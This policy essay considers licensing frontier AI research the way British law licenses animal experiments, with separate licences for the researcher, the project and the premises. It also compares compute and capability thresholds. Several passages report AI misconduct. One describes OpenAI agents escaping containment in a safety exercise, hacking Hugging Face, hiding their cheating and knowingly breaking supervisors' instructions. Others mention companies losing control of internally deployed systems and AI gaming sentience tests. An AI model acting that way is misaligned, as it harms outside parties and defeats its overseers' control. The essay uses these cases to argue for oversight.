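# Licensing researchers, projects and laboratories separately in frontier AI research

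## What frontier AI research is and what a licence does

A licence is permission from a public authority to do something that the law otherwise forbids. Governments license dentists, airlines, drug makers and banks. Since 2023, politicians, researchers and company executives have proposed licences for artificial intelligence (AI) too. Most of the prominent proposals would license the company that builds an AI model, or the model itself.

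British animal research works under a more demanding rule. The *Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986* (the 1986 Act) forbids an experiment on a protected animal unless the person, the programme of work and the place all have permission. The government's guidance, *Research and testing using animals*, lists the three licences that must be in force before work starts. The question is whether a government could apply this kind of rule, a three-licence system, to the most advanced AI research, and whether that would make the research safer.

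### The research in question

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the newest models behind OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, and the work of building and testing them. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper by researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) defined the term more narrowly as highly capable models, adaptable to many tasks, that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. The definition covers models that have not been proven dangerous because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, and waiting for proof would make it too late to take precautions during training. They excluded narrow models, such as a drug-discovery system that other researchers used to generate more than 40,000 candidate poisons, because more specific laws suit those better. They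 also conceded that their definition is too imprecise to serve as a legal one.

A frontier model begins as a structure of random numbers with no abilities. A training run turns it into a working model. Thousands of specialised chips process huge amounts of data and adjust the numbers until the model can write software or pass a bar exam. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, gives the example of OpenAI, which trained ChatGPT on Microsoft's computers. Engineers measure the size of a run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. A compute threshold is the number of operations above which a rule applies, and the rule covers only runs larger than that.

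An evaluation is a test of what a model can do and how it behaves. For example, a tester might ask a model for help with a biological weapon and judge how much the answers would help a novice. Developers can run evaluations during training, before release and afterwards.

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools, with little human direction. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers build agents by giving a model memory, a web browser and control of a computer, and by writing the code that connects these to the model. The report's example is Manus, which searches the web, writes software and buys things online. The definition in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also includes the possibility that agents can hand tasks to other agents.

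*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only inside the organisation that developed it. For example, the AI company Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, according to a company figure quoted in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026).

Internal deployment matters for licensing because a rule that begins at public release misses it. Staff inside a company can sometimes do things to a model that customers cannot, such as rewriting its standing instructions or linking several systems so that one decides when to use the others. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* describes a first series of real incidents in 2026 in which companies lost control of AI systems to a limited extent, and traces all of them to internal deployment. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*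 examined four regulatory frameworks and found gaps in each that might let internal use escape oversight. The need to cover internal use is the best reason to look at animal research, because the 1986 Act governs the experiment whether or not it leads to a product, while drug approval, the more usual comparison, is mainly a check on what reaches the market.

### Registration, certification and licensing

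People who call for AI licences do not always mean the same thing. *Occupational Regulation in the EU and UK* (Koumenta, Humphris and colleagues, 2014), a study for the British government's business department, draws the relevant distinctions for occupations, and they apply well to AI.

Registration requires practitioners to give a regulator their name and address before they practise, but not to demonstrate any skill. Certification is voluntary and attests competence. An engineer who meets the standard may use the title Chartered Engineer, but an engineer without the title may still work. Licensing makes it unlawful to do the work without meeting the criteria. Britain licenses pharmacists, dentists, midwives, driving instructors and private security guards in this sense.

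Suppose a laboratory wants to start a large training run. Under registration, it tells the state and goes ahead. Under certification, its researchers may hold a safety qualification, but the laboratory can hire people without one. Under licensing, it must apply to the state for permission and wait for a decision, and the state may refuse.

Information Age's *AI development needs state control, says pioneer* reports that Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists who laid the foundations of modern AI, wanted AI companies to register with government so that it could audit them, and wanted people who develop AI to have ethical training as doctors do. Each request falls into a different one of the two milder categories. Neither amounts to a licence unless a government also bars people or companies that have not complied from doing the work.

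A scheme can also be called registration but work much more like a licence. The US Federal Select Agent Program, which covers certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, requires most people who possess or use them to "register". But as Anderljung and colleagues describe it, the programme also involves security risk assessments to keep out bad actors, rules on handling, and inspections. Whether the authority can refuse an application is a more reliable guide to the type of scheme than its name.

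A licence differs from most other regulation because a developer must get it before the work begins. Anderljung and colleagues set out three ways to make developers follow safety standards, from least to most severe. Companies can regulate themselves and seek voluntary certificates. A supervisory authority can impose rules and punish breaches by publicising them, fining the company or excluding it from the market. Or the government can require a licence. Smith contrasts licensing with liability, under which a developer pays compensation after harm has happened.

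The argument for requiring permission beforehand is that later penalties cannot undo some harms. If a thief copies a model during training, fining the developer does not recover the copy. The argument against is that all applicants have to wait, including the many whose work is harmless, and that a regulator has to judge a danger before anyone has seen it. Anderljung and colleagues warned that early rules might lock in a poor understanding of the technology, burden safety research and strengthen the leading companies. They thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest activities, where other approaches look inadequate. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that ordinary American rule-making procedure is too slow for licensing a fast-moving technology, and that Congress would need to write exemptions from that procedure.

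A licence lets the regulator attach conditions, inspect the holder, and withdraw the licence as a penalty for breaking the conditions. Withdrawal can stop the work at once, whereas a company that can afford a fine may pay it and continue.

### How licensing entered the AI debate

The idea reached a wide public on 16 May 2023, at a US Senate subcommittee hearing on rules for AI. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) lists the witnesses as Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI; Christina Montgomery of IBM; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University. When Senator John Kennedy asked what they would do, Altman proposed a new agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" (Fox News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*) and could take the licence away. "Effort" could mean a company, a model or a single project, and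 a licensing law would have to specify which.

*Certified Safe* (2024), a study of how approval of frontier AI might work, collects the main statements on licensing. Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, told the Senate that a licensing regime should include security guarantees before developers deploy their models. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who had led the May hearing, proposed licensing developers on condition that they manage risk, test models before deployment, govern their data and report incidents. Under their proposal, a regulator could audit any company that applied for a licence.

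All of these attach the licence to a company or a model. *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States* (2022) had already reviewed licensure or certification of AI developers as one of nine possible policies, but licensing individuals played little part in the 2023 proposals.

Anderljung and colleagues gave the most careful treatment of that year, distinguishing a licence to deploy a model from a licence to develop one. A deployment licence resembles the approval of a medicine, in that the developer shows that the model meets safety standards and may then release it widely. They doubted that this would be enough for models capable of large-scale harm, because a model can leak before release. Its developer may also use it internally or try it on a small group of testers, which makes development hard to separate from deployment. Some developers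 may never intend a wide release and may instead use the model to make other products to sell.

A development licence would set conditions on the work in these cases. The developer might have to protect the model against theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before each new training run. The white paper says that approval at this stage is less common than approval to market a product, and cites experimental aircraft as a precedent. In the United States an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before anyone may test it, because a test flight is research and is also dangerous.

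A government could license "either the activity or the entity", according to a footnote in the white paper. These options broadly correspond to two of the three licences in the animal system. Licensing the activity resembles a project licence, which permits a defined programme of work with its purpose, methods and limits. Licensing the entity resembles an establishment licence, which permits an organisation to host such work at named premises. The footnote omits the third type, a personal licence, which permits a named individual to carry out specified kinds of experiment.

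Smith's sketch came closer to licensing a place, because Microsoft would hold a licence for the data centres where OpenAI trains its models. OpenAI would apply for a development licence to train a particular model in one of them, and would apply again before releasing the model to customers. Each stage would have its own conditions.

The industry's enthusiasm for licensing did not last. Fortune (2025) reported that when Altman testified before the Senate again in May 2025, he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down".

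### ControlAI's three licences

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a later policy brief from a campaign group that wants binding limits on advanced AI, proposes a "three-tiered" licensing scheme whose tiers are kinds of activity. Because it has three licences, a reader could easily mistake it for the animal system applied to AI.

A training licence would apply to developers who want to train a model using more than 10^25 FLOP. Applicants would have to present plans for reducing risk, including a way to shut the system down. A compute licence would apply to data centres and cloud providers that can perform more than 10^17 operations per second. They would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are. An application licence would apply to developers who build on a model that already has a licence, and approval would be automatic where the new application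 adds no significant capability. Under a second version of ControlAI's brief, written for governments in general, the regulator could withdraw licences, delete AI systems and pursue developers through the criminal courts if they broke its prohibitions.

The two thresholds serve different purposes. A data centre running at full capacity at 10^17 operations per second would take 10^8 seconds, a little over three years, to complete a training run of 10^25 operations. To finish in three months, it would have to be more than ten times as fast. The compute licence would therefore cover many sites that could not complete a large training run on their own in a practical time, which makes sense if the aim is to stop developers from spreading a run across smaller suppliers.

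The compute licence overlaps with the animal system because it is partly a licence for a place. But its holder is the supplier of computing power, who may know little about customers' experiments, whereas the holder of an establishment licence hosts the research. The scheme also doesn't identify the individuals who do the work. An experiment in which researchers let agents built on an existing model attack a test network involves no large training run and no product for customers, so it would fall outside the training licence and quite possibly outside the application licence. ControlAI would separately prohibit AI systems from escaping their designated environments, but that ban doesn't specify who may run the experiment, by what method and where, all of which a three-licence system settles in advance.

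### The nearest proposals

The closest match is a proposal for AI used in science. *Risks of AI Scientists* (2024) proposes that anyone who wants to use an autonomous scientific agent should first take training, pass a test and obtain a licence. The agent's operator would log every session under the user's licence number, and users could lose their licence for irresponsible use. The paper also suggests that researchers submit each proposal, with its objectives and risks, to a committee like those that review clinical studies. This combines a personal licence with project approval, but does not cover the premises where the work is done. It also applies to people who use AI agents for research, not to the developers who build and test frontier models, whose work has different hazards.

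*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) treats the American committees that review animal experiments and inspect laboratories as a "partial model" for overseeing research that might affect the welfare of AI systems. This oversight would protect AI systems, as the committees protect laboratory animals. A licensing system for public safety would use similar reviews and inspections to protect people, and it does not depend on whether AI systems can suffer.

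| Scheme | Person | Work | Organisation or place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anderljung and colleagues | None | Developing or deploying a frontier model | The developer, as an alternative to licensing the activity |
| Smith | None | Training a model; deploying it | The data centre |
| ControlAI | None | Training above 10^25 FLOP; applications built on a licensed model | Data centres and cloud providers above 10^17 FLOP per second |
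| *Risks of AI Scientists* | Each user of a scientific agent | Each research proposal, through a committee | None |
| 1986 Act | Each person who carries out procedures | The programme of work | The premises |

No published proposal appears to combine all three licences for frontier AI, so the design has to draw on several sources. Its structure comes from the 1986 Act, its laboratory licence from plans to license developers and data centres, and its project and personal licences from animal research and scattered suggestions such as those for scientific agents. The laboratory licence has by far the most support, so it is the natural baseline. If a regulator could already refuse or close an unsafe laboratory, what would it gain by also approving each project, and what more by licensing each researcher?

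## How Britain licenses the person, the project and the place in animal research

Section 3 of Britain's *Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986* requires every regulated procedure to meet three conditions. A regulated procedure is, roughly, one that may hurt the animal at least as much as a skilfully inserted needle. The person carrying it out must hold a personal licence for that kind of procedure on that kind of animal. The procedure must be part of a programme of work under a project licence that authorises it, and it must take place somewhere that the project licence names. The Act protects living vertebrates other than humans, plus cephalopods such as octopuses. The Home Office's Animals in Science Regulation Unit issues the licences for people, projects and places in England, Scotland and Wales.

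Section 3 mentions only two licences. Section 2B adds the establishment licence, without which an organisation may not run this kind of work anywhere. Section 5 also prevents a project licence from naming a place that has no establishment licence, unless the work has to happen elsewhere, as with a study of wild animals where they live. The applicant must then give a scientific reason, and the project licence must identify the site.

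Under the Act as passed in 1986, both the personal licence and the project licence had to specify the place, and the organisation held a certificate rather than a licence. *The Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 Amendment Regulations 2012* (2012) deleted the words "the personal licence and" from section 3, and the same reform turned the certificates into licences from January 2013. Since then, a personal licence has recorded what its holder may do and to which animals, but not where.

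### Why the 1986 Act added the project

Britain had licensed animal experiments for 110 years before the 1986 Act. *Animal research in the UK* (Smith, Bussell and colleagues, 2026) describes the Cruelty to Animals Act 1876 as the world's first comprehensive legal framework for protecting laboratory animals. The 1876 Act required licences for experiments and introduced the principle that scientific necessity must justify an animal's suffering. The 1986 Act repealed it. The paper, co-written by someone who works at the Home Office, counts the evaluation of whole projects and a compulsory weighing of harms and benefits among the newer law's innovations.

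The wording Parliament passed suggests why projects needed their own licence. Section 5 required the Home Secretary, when deciding on a project licence, to weigh the likely harm to the animals against the likely benefit of the programme. To do that, an official needs a description of the programme's purpose, the animals it will use and what will happen to them, which testing a surgeon's skill or inspecting an operating theatre would not provide. Section 5 also required the work to serve one of a list of purposes and the applicant to have considered ways of doing it without animals. A project could use cats, dogs, primates or horses only if no other species was suitable or the scientists could not practicably obtain one that was.

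Smith and colleagues also credit the 1986 Act with introducing the "three Rs", which Russell and Burch developed in 1959. Replacement means using a method without animals wherever a satisfactory one exists. Reduction means using the fewest animals that will answer the question, and refinement means causing the least suffering. The original Act covered these principles only in part, and the section that defines all three dates from January 2013.

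### What the establishment has to provide

Universities, drug companies and contract laboratories apply for establishment licences. The Home Office may grant one only if the applicant and the premises meet the Act's requirements. It attaches standard conditions to every licence and publishes them in three lists, one each for establishment, project and personal licences.

An establishment licence specifies which kinds of animal the organisation may keep or use, and in which areas. The holder must provide suitable equipment and enough trained staff, have competent people check the animals at least once a day, and prevent escapes and intrusions. Inspectors can enter all the animal areas at any reasonable time. The holder must also take all reasonable steps to prevent unauthorised procedures on the premises, so a university shares responsibility with its researchers for preventing unlicensed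 experiments in its buildings.

The application must nominate suitable people for five duties. These are the named persons:

- the Named Animal Care and Welfare Officer, who oversees the care of the animals;
- the Named Veterinary Surgeon, who advises on their welfare and treatment (another suitably qualified person can take this role);
- the Named Information Officer, who makes sure that staff can find out what they need to know about each species;
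- the Named Training and Competency Officer, who makes sure that staff have training, and supervision until they have shown that they are competent;
- the Named Person Responsible for Compliance, who makes sure that the establishment keeps to its licence.

One person may hold more than one of these posts if the Home Office agrees. A welfare officer or vet who is worried about an animal's condition must tell the researcher in charge of it. If nobody can reach the researcher, the officer or vet must make sure that the animal is cared for or, if necessary, humanely killed. The Act also allows both to contact a government inspector directly. Vets have their own professional standards too. Under *Named Veterinary Surgeons*, guidance from the Royal College of Veterinary Surgeons, vets in this post should keep in regular contact with the licence holder and advise researchers on recognising pain.

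An establishment licence lasts until the Home Office revokes it. The Home Office must change the licence, or revoke it if necessary, when significant alterations to the premises could harm the animals' welfare.

These requirements are the same whatever the experiment, so a well-run animal house could meet them all and still host a study that was pointless or needlessly painful.

### What the project has to justify

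The scientist who will take overall responsibility for a programme of work applies for the project licence. That person must have studied a relevant science, know the species, and have training in designing animal studies. The application sets out the aims, the procedures, the animals and the places. It also includes a plain-language summary, which the Home Office publishes without the applicant's name.

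Every licensed establishment must maintain an Animal Welfare and Ethical Review Body, which carries out the first review of a project. Its members include the welfare officer, the vet and, where the establishment carries out procedures, a scientist. According to Smith and colleagues, an applicant drafts the proposal with the institution's welfare experts, submits it to this body, and must act on its comments before the Home Office sees the application. The Home Office makes the decision, but the establishment must keep a record of the body's advice and any decisions that followed for three years, so an inspector can find out whether the laboratory ignored a warning.

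A Home Office inspector, usually a vet with research experience, then evaluates the programme, normally within 40 working days for each round of review. The inspector assesses the scientific aims and expected benefits, checks the application against the three Rs, and classifies the likely severity of each procedure as non-recovery (the animal never wakes from the anaesthetic), mild, moderate or severe.

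Section 5B of the *Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986* requires the Home Office to carry out a harm-benefit analysis, which assesses whether a project's expected outcome justifies the harm to the animals in suffering, pain and distress. The Home Office must take account of ethical considerations and the expected benefit to people, animals or the environment.

The Act provides no formula for this, so the result depends on judgment. It does not specify how much pain in mice a given chance of a better medicine would justify, and the four severity classes are ranks that cannot be added up. The regulator refers some of the hardest cases to the Animals in Science Committee, an independent advisory body. These include severe procedures on cats, dogs, horses or primates, and projects of any kind that raise novel or contentious issues.

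The law also rules out some procedures whatever their expected benefit. The Home Office may not license procedures on great apes. Under the standard conditions, a project also may not include a procedure that may cause severe pain, suffering or distress that is likely to last and cannot be relieved.

The Home Office can only forecast a project's benefits when it approves the project, so the Act requires it to review some projects later. For those that use primates or involve severe procedures, it must assess whether the work achieved its objectives, how much harm the animals suffered and what others could learn from it. It adds the findings to the project's published summary. The findings give inspectors evidence for judging similar applications, though they come too late to correct the original decision.

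The finished licence names its holder and states which procedures the holder's team may carry out, on which animals and where. It also states the severity classification of each procedure, which limits the suffering the team may cause. The holder must arrange suitable supervision for everyone who carries out procedures, make sure they know the limits, and keep an up-to-date record of each animal, what happened to it and who did the work.

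A project licence lasts five years at most, and any change to it requires a further favourable evaluation. It ends when its holder dies, unless the establishment tells the Home Office within seven days of learning of the death. If it does, the licence normally continues for 28 days from that notice, and the establishment takes over responsibility for compliance.

### What the person has to learn

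Anyone aged 18 or over can apply for a personal licence. Applicants normally need an endorsement from the establishment's training officer, who must know their education, training, experience and character. The Home Office must be satisfied that the applicant has the right training for the procedures and is competent to carry them out under the conditions of the licence. The licence specifies which kinds of procedure the holder may carry out and on which kinds of animal.

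One of those conditions is that new licence holders may carry out procedures only under suitable supervision from the project licence holder or an experienced colleague until they are competent. People receive the licence before they are fully skilled because they cannot master an injection or an operation on a living animal without doing it.

The conditions give the holder "primary responsibility for the welfare of the animals" on which that person has carried out procedures. The holder must stop any unnecessary pain, get veterinary help when an animal needs it, and arrange care for when nobody from the experiment is there. Before starting, the holder must take all reasonable steps to check that both the personal and the project licence cover the work. An unlicensed assistant may help only with tasks that need no technical knowledge or skill.

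A personal licence, like an establishment licence, lasts until the Home Office revokes it, but the Home Office must review it at least every five years.

### A student's first injection

Suppose a doctoral student needs to inject mice with an experimental painkiller. She is not entitled to do so just because her university has held an establishment licence for decades and her supervisor has a project licence for pain research.

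She takes the required training and passes an examination in theory and practice. The training officer endorses her application, and the regulator grants her a personal licence that covers injections in mice. The law would then allow her to begin under supervision, but most institutions add another step, the study plan, which Smith and colleagues describe. The researcher writes one for each experiment, and the project licence holder and the welfare officer must approve it. It sets out day by day what will happen to which animals, what side effects to expect and when to stop. It can also be used to check the planned procedures against each person's training.

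On the day, an experienced colleague supervises her as she gives the injection. The label on the cage shows the project licence number, the protocol, its start date and her name. She keeps a record of what she did and who supervised her.

Changing one detail at a time shows what each licence contributes. If the student gives a larger dose than the project licence permits, her training is still sound and the room is still suitable, but nobody has weighed the harm of that dose. A visiting professor with thirty years' experience abroad who gives the injection without a British personal licence breaks the law, however good the project is. If the student moves the mice to an unlisted room down the corridor, she is keeping them in a room that the regulator has never accepted as fit for them. Checks on her skill and the building would not reveal whether another team had already published the data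 she hopes to collect. The project licence makes her supervisor responsible for avoiding such repetition.

The checks also overlap on purpose. The establishment's training officer vouches for the student, the project licence holder supervises her, and she has to know the limits of the project licence even though someone else holds it. Several people would have to miss a mistake about what the licence allows before it affected a mouse.

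### Standard Condition 18

Experiments can go worse than planned even if everyone follows the rules. Suppose the painkiller turns out to be toxic and the mice become much sicker than the project licence allows. The student must tell her supervisor as soon as possible. Standard Condition 18 of the project licence then requires her supervisor to tell the Home Office.

The government's guidance, *Research and testing using animals*, gives the supervisor 72 hours to report in three cases. The first is that the animals have suffered, or are likely to suffer, more than the licence allows. The second is that the team has breached, or is likely to breach, another control in the licence, such as a humane endpoint, the stage at which the team must end an animal's suffering. The third is an adverse effect that the licence does not mention, even if it is less severe than effects the licence allows. If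 the team wants to keep the animals alive after a breach of the limits, it must ask for permission immediately, because keeping them alive without authorisation is unlawful.

Smith and colleagues describe these reports as notices of compliance breaches, and give the example of an animal that dies unexpectedly during a procedure. According to the regulator, sending a Standard Condition 18 report is part of complying with the licence and differs from reporting a potential breach. That distinction matters for how willingly scientists report. On the form, the team explains how it could avoid a repeat, with input from the welfare officer and the vet. The regulator can then give advice, consider a change to the licence or investigate.

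The regulator received 2,466 of these reports in 2024, slightly more than one for every active project licence. It confirmed 146 cases of non-compliance from all sources that year, so most reports did not lead to a finding of non-compliance. They did show the regulator where scientists' forecasts of harm had been wrong, which it could not have learned by inspecting the building or examining the researcher.

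### The size of the system

At the end of 2024 the regulator oversaw 134 licensed establishments, 2,315 active project licences and 13,311 active personal licences, an average of about 17 projects and 99 licensed people per establishment. That year it granted 2,164 personal licences and 472 project licences, but only two establishment licences.

The regulator made 3,440 amendments to establishment licences in 2024, about 26 for each establishment, compared with 905 to project licences and 738 to personal licences. An establishment licence has no end date, but it needs constant updating because the individual rooms and named persons it lists change often.

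Procedures far outnumber licences. *Still too many animals are suffering for science* (2026), by Naturewatch, which campaigns against animal experiments, cites the official total of 2.54 million procedures in 2025, down 3.81% in a year. That implies about 2.64 million in 2024, or more than 1,100 for each active project licence. The Home Office could not approve each procedure individually, so it approves a programme and its limits, and relies on the licence holders to keep each experiment within them.

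The Animals in Science Regulation Unit's latest annual report covers 2024 and appeared in December 2025. The Home Office's *Annual Statistics of Scientific Procedures on Living Animals, Great Britain, 2025* (2026) covers the procedures themselves and draws on 2,690 returns from researchers.

### Sanctions

Carrying out a regulated procedure without the necessary licences is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. Breaking a condition of a licence is not in itself a crime, and the licence remains valid. The regulator deals with most breaches through sanctions of increasing severity, set out in its report on 2024.

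| Sanction | When the regulator uses it | Number in 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inspector advice | A minor breach with little or no effect on welfare, agreed facts, no intention to evade the rules and a low risk of repetition | 139 |
| Compliance letter | Most cases where advice is not enough; the letter can count as evidence if another breach follows within five years | 36 |
| Change to the licence | The holder needs retraining or must send in reports; suspension where animals are at risk | None listed |
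| Compliance notice | The holder must take a specified action, usually by a deadline, or face suspension, change or loss of the licence | 2 |
| Revocation | The most serious cases, such as disregard for the law that causes avoidable suffering | None listed |
| Prosecution | Extremely serious cases, which the regulator refers to the prosecuting authorities | None listed |

A single case can lead to several sanctions against different people. In 110 of the 146 cases, inspector advice was the only sanction. The regulator also revoked three establishment licences in 2024, but these are not listed among the sanctions. The holders may have requested the revocations, since the Act allows the Home Office to revoke a licence at the holder's request.

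The more severe sanctions seem to be little used in other years too. *Launch a public inquiry into the regulation of animal experimentation*, Egan's September 2026 petition to Parliament, states that non-compliance has led to no fines or prosecutions in the last ten years. This is a campaigner's figure, not an official one, but the figures for 2024 are consistent with it. The 2024 figures could equally mean that most breaches are minor or that the regulator is reluctant to punish.

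Holders have some protection against losing a licence unfairly. Before revoking a licence or changing it against the holder's wishes, the Home Office must give written reasons and allow at least 28 days for the holder to ask to contest the decision. If the holder does, a judge, former judge or experienced lawyer hears the case and reports to the Home Office, which must take the report into account. But the Home Office can suspend a licence immediately, for up to three months, if animals' welfare urgently requires it. Whenever it suspends or revokes a licence, it must make sure that doing so does not harm the animals, which still need care when a laboratory closes.

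### The 2021 reform

Until July 2021, the regulator assigned inspectors to particular establishments. It then ended those assignments and separated licensing from compliance, so one team of inspectors now assesses applications and another handles audits and possible breaches. Audits of an establishment's systems replaced the earlier inspection programme. The regulator describes these audits as mainly supportive and educational, although they can uncover breaches.

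The regulator said it made the change to bring its methods into line with modern regulatory practice, as part of a wider programme meant to protect animals better, reassure the public and increase efficiency. An inspector who visits the same laboratory for years learns how it really works, but may become too friendly with the staff or reluctant to find fault with a project that the same inspector recommended. Separate teams reduce that risk, but the person who judges whether a project's safeguards are adequate may never have seen the laboratory that will apply them. A regulator of frontier AI would probably find it harder to keep its inspectors at a distance from the companies, because it would have far fewer laboratories to oversee.

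The regulator paused the reform in 2022 to gather feedback from establishments. It restarted the reform in 2023, when it also reviewed how the whole organisation worked, and spent 2024 preparing a new structure. Confirmed cases of non-compliance rose from 122 in 2021 to 175 in 2022, then fell to 169 in 2023 and 146 in 2024. These totals don't show whether the new arrangement works better, because confirmed cases could fall if laboratories were complying more or if the regulator were detecting fewer breaches.

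## Which AI experiments would need a licence

A three-licence system needs a rule for deciding which work requires the licences. In British animal research, the rule is based on possible harm to the animal. Section 2 of the *Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986* defines a regulated procedure as one applied to a protected animal for a scientific or educational purpose, and that may cause pain, suffering, distress or lasting harm at least equal to that of inserting a needle "in accordance with good veterinary practice". An AI law would have to define which experiments need all three licences, but AI research has no similarly simple measure of harm.

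### The needle threshold

The Home Office's *Guidance on the operation of the Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986* (2014) calls the harm caused by inserting a needle the "lower threshold". Dosing an animal can cross it, and so can withholding food or letting animals with harmful genetic defects breed. The definition covers anything that "may" have this effect, so a researcher who hopes to avoid causing pain still needs the licences if pain is possible. Ordinary farming and veterinary treatment fall outside the definition, even though they may well cause more pain than a needle does.

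Several procedures on one animal can together cross the Act's threshold, even if each is too mild to count alone. The Act also disregards the effect of painkillers and anaesthetics, so an operation on an unconscious rat needs licences if it would hurt a conscious one. Giving the anaesthetic for an experiment is itself a regulated procedure.

The threshold works because, before an injection, the researcher knows which animal will be harmed, can draw on experience of the same injection in similar animals, and can compare the likely pain with a familiar minimum. The regulator can grade any harm above that minimum. Some cases remain unclear, such as psychological stress or a change of diet, and the Home Office advises researchers on those individually.

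### Research that might create sentient AI

AI research most resembles an animal experiment when it might create a system able to suffer, because the harm would again fall on the subject of the experiment. In *The Edge of Sentience*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch (2024) proposes a licence for companies that try to create "artificial sentience candidates", or whose work carries even a small risk of creating one. A system is a sentience candidate if there is a realistic possibility that it has feelings such as pain or pleasure, and enough evidence of that possibility to make ignoring it irresponsible and to allow people to design precautions.

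To get the licence, a company would have to sign up to a code of good practice and, if necessary, help pay for writing one. Birch tentatively suggests what the code would require, borrowing from the regulation of animal research. The company would explain how the benefits of its work might balance the risks, and an independent panel would evaluate the explanation. It would have to publish immediately any AI behaviour that counts as a sign of sentience in animals, and disclose how many sentience candidates it was producing and of what type. Birch cites British animal research, where panel members must not divulge what they read, as evidence that a country can forbid wholly secret experiments and still protect confidential information. The scheme combines a company licence with something like project review, but has no licence for individuals.

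Birch concedes that it is hard to decide which work the scheme should cover. One option is to cover only systems that are plausible candidates for consciousness under current theories. That would include neuron-by-neuron copies of simple animal brains and small programs built to match a theory. It would leave out the large language models behind chatbots, which have caused most of the public debate. Adding those models would bring in virtually the whole AI industry. No accepted test could settle the matter, and Birch warns that an AI system or its designer might learn the criteria and game them.

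The philosopher Thomas Metzinger wanted a global ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it. Birch objects that most AI researchers do not believe they are running this risk, so "knowingly" would excuse nearly all of them, even though they could still be reckless, like a drunk driver who feels perfectly safe. Birch would accept a very broad definition of the research that needs a licence, because following a code of practice burdens the industry much less than stopping work.

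That argument is weaker for a three-licence system. Getting three separate permissions is more demanding than signing a code, so the trigger has to separate dangerous work from the rest more accurately.

### When the harm falls on outsiders

A licensing system for public safety is less like animal research licensing, because most of the people who could be harmed take no part in the experiment. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for answers to the assignment OpenAI had set them. They also tried to hide their cheating, and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions.

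Someone applying a needle-style test to that exercise beforehand would have had to think of Hugging Face as a possible victim, estimate the chance of a break-in, and judge how bad it would be. An animal researcher only has to judge how bad the harm would be, and has past experiments as a guide. The exercise also involved no giant training run, so its size would have given little warning of the danger.

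The Act's treatment of anaesthetics suggests a partial remedy. Containment, such as a closed test network, is roughly like an anaesthetic in surgery, since it prevents harm if it works. A law could disregard containment when deciding whether an experiment needs a licence, and consider its quality only when deciding whether to grant one. The OpenAI exercise, which involved a thousand agents with a strong incentive to find answers, is plainly a matter for a regulator if one assumes that the containment will fail, even though it looks harmless if one assumes that it will hold.

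### Compute thresholds

Legislators have mostly set thresholds by counting the operations used to train a model rather than by forecasting harm. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 and includes later fine-tuning in the total. A US Senate bill, S. 2938, also uses 10^26, but the Energy Secretary could propose a different definition for Congress to approve, according to Congress Docket.

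The main advantage of a compute threshold is that a developer can apply it before starting. The developer can calculate the size of a planned run, and the regulator should get the same answer. Counting all the training that goes into a model also prevents a company from avoiding the threshold by splitting one large run into several small ones, much as the 1986 Act counts mild procedures together.

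But the number of operations measures only an experiment's size, and a small experiment can be dangerous. Suppose a researcher downloads an open-weight model, one whose trained numbers are public, and fine-tunes it (trains it further on a small set of examples) to stop it refusing requests for help with cyberattacks. Eight chips that each perform 10^15 operations per second would complete about 5 × 10^21 operations in a week. At that rate, they would take 40 years to reach 10^25 and 400 years to reach 10^26. Any threshold low enough to cover this work would also cover ordinary software companies.

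A compute threshold also becomes outdated as training methods improve. Developers can produce the same abilities with fewer operations, so increasingly dangerous models fall below a fixed threshold. The threshold applies to training, so it does not cover experiments on a finished model unless the law extends it to everything anyone does with that model.

### Capabilities found in testing

A capability threshold applies when a model can do something dangerous, however little computation it took to build. Anthropic's safety policy includes one for AI that speeds up AI research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes its two conditions. First, the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Second, the acceleration must plausibly come from AI automating the research rather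 than from more computing power or other inputs.

People who knew the definition still disagreed about whether Anthropic had met it. In early November 2026 the company said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra's colleagues at the nonprofit evaluator METR had just finished a study of the company with access to internal data. After reading their public report, Cotra concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. On 10 November Anthropic announced in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. If the need for a licence had depended on this judgement, the company would have had a reason to delay making it.

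Timing is also a problem, because a test can find an ability only after training has produced it. The test may itself be the dangerous experiment, as OpenAI's exercise was. Anthropic's phrase "observe or expect" helps because, like "may" in the 1986 Act, it requires a forecast. A regulator could assume that a new model has every dangerous ability of its predecessor until tests show otherwise.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

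Politicians can also name the dangerous abilities in the law. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would ban AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or is capable of destroying humanity. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary of their plans, included systems that someone could "easily" modify to match human abilities.

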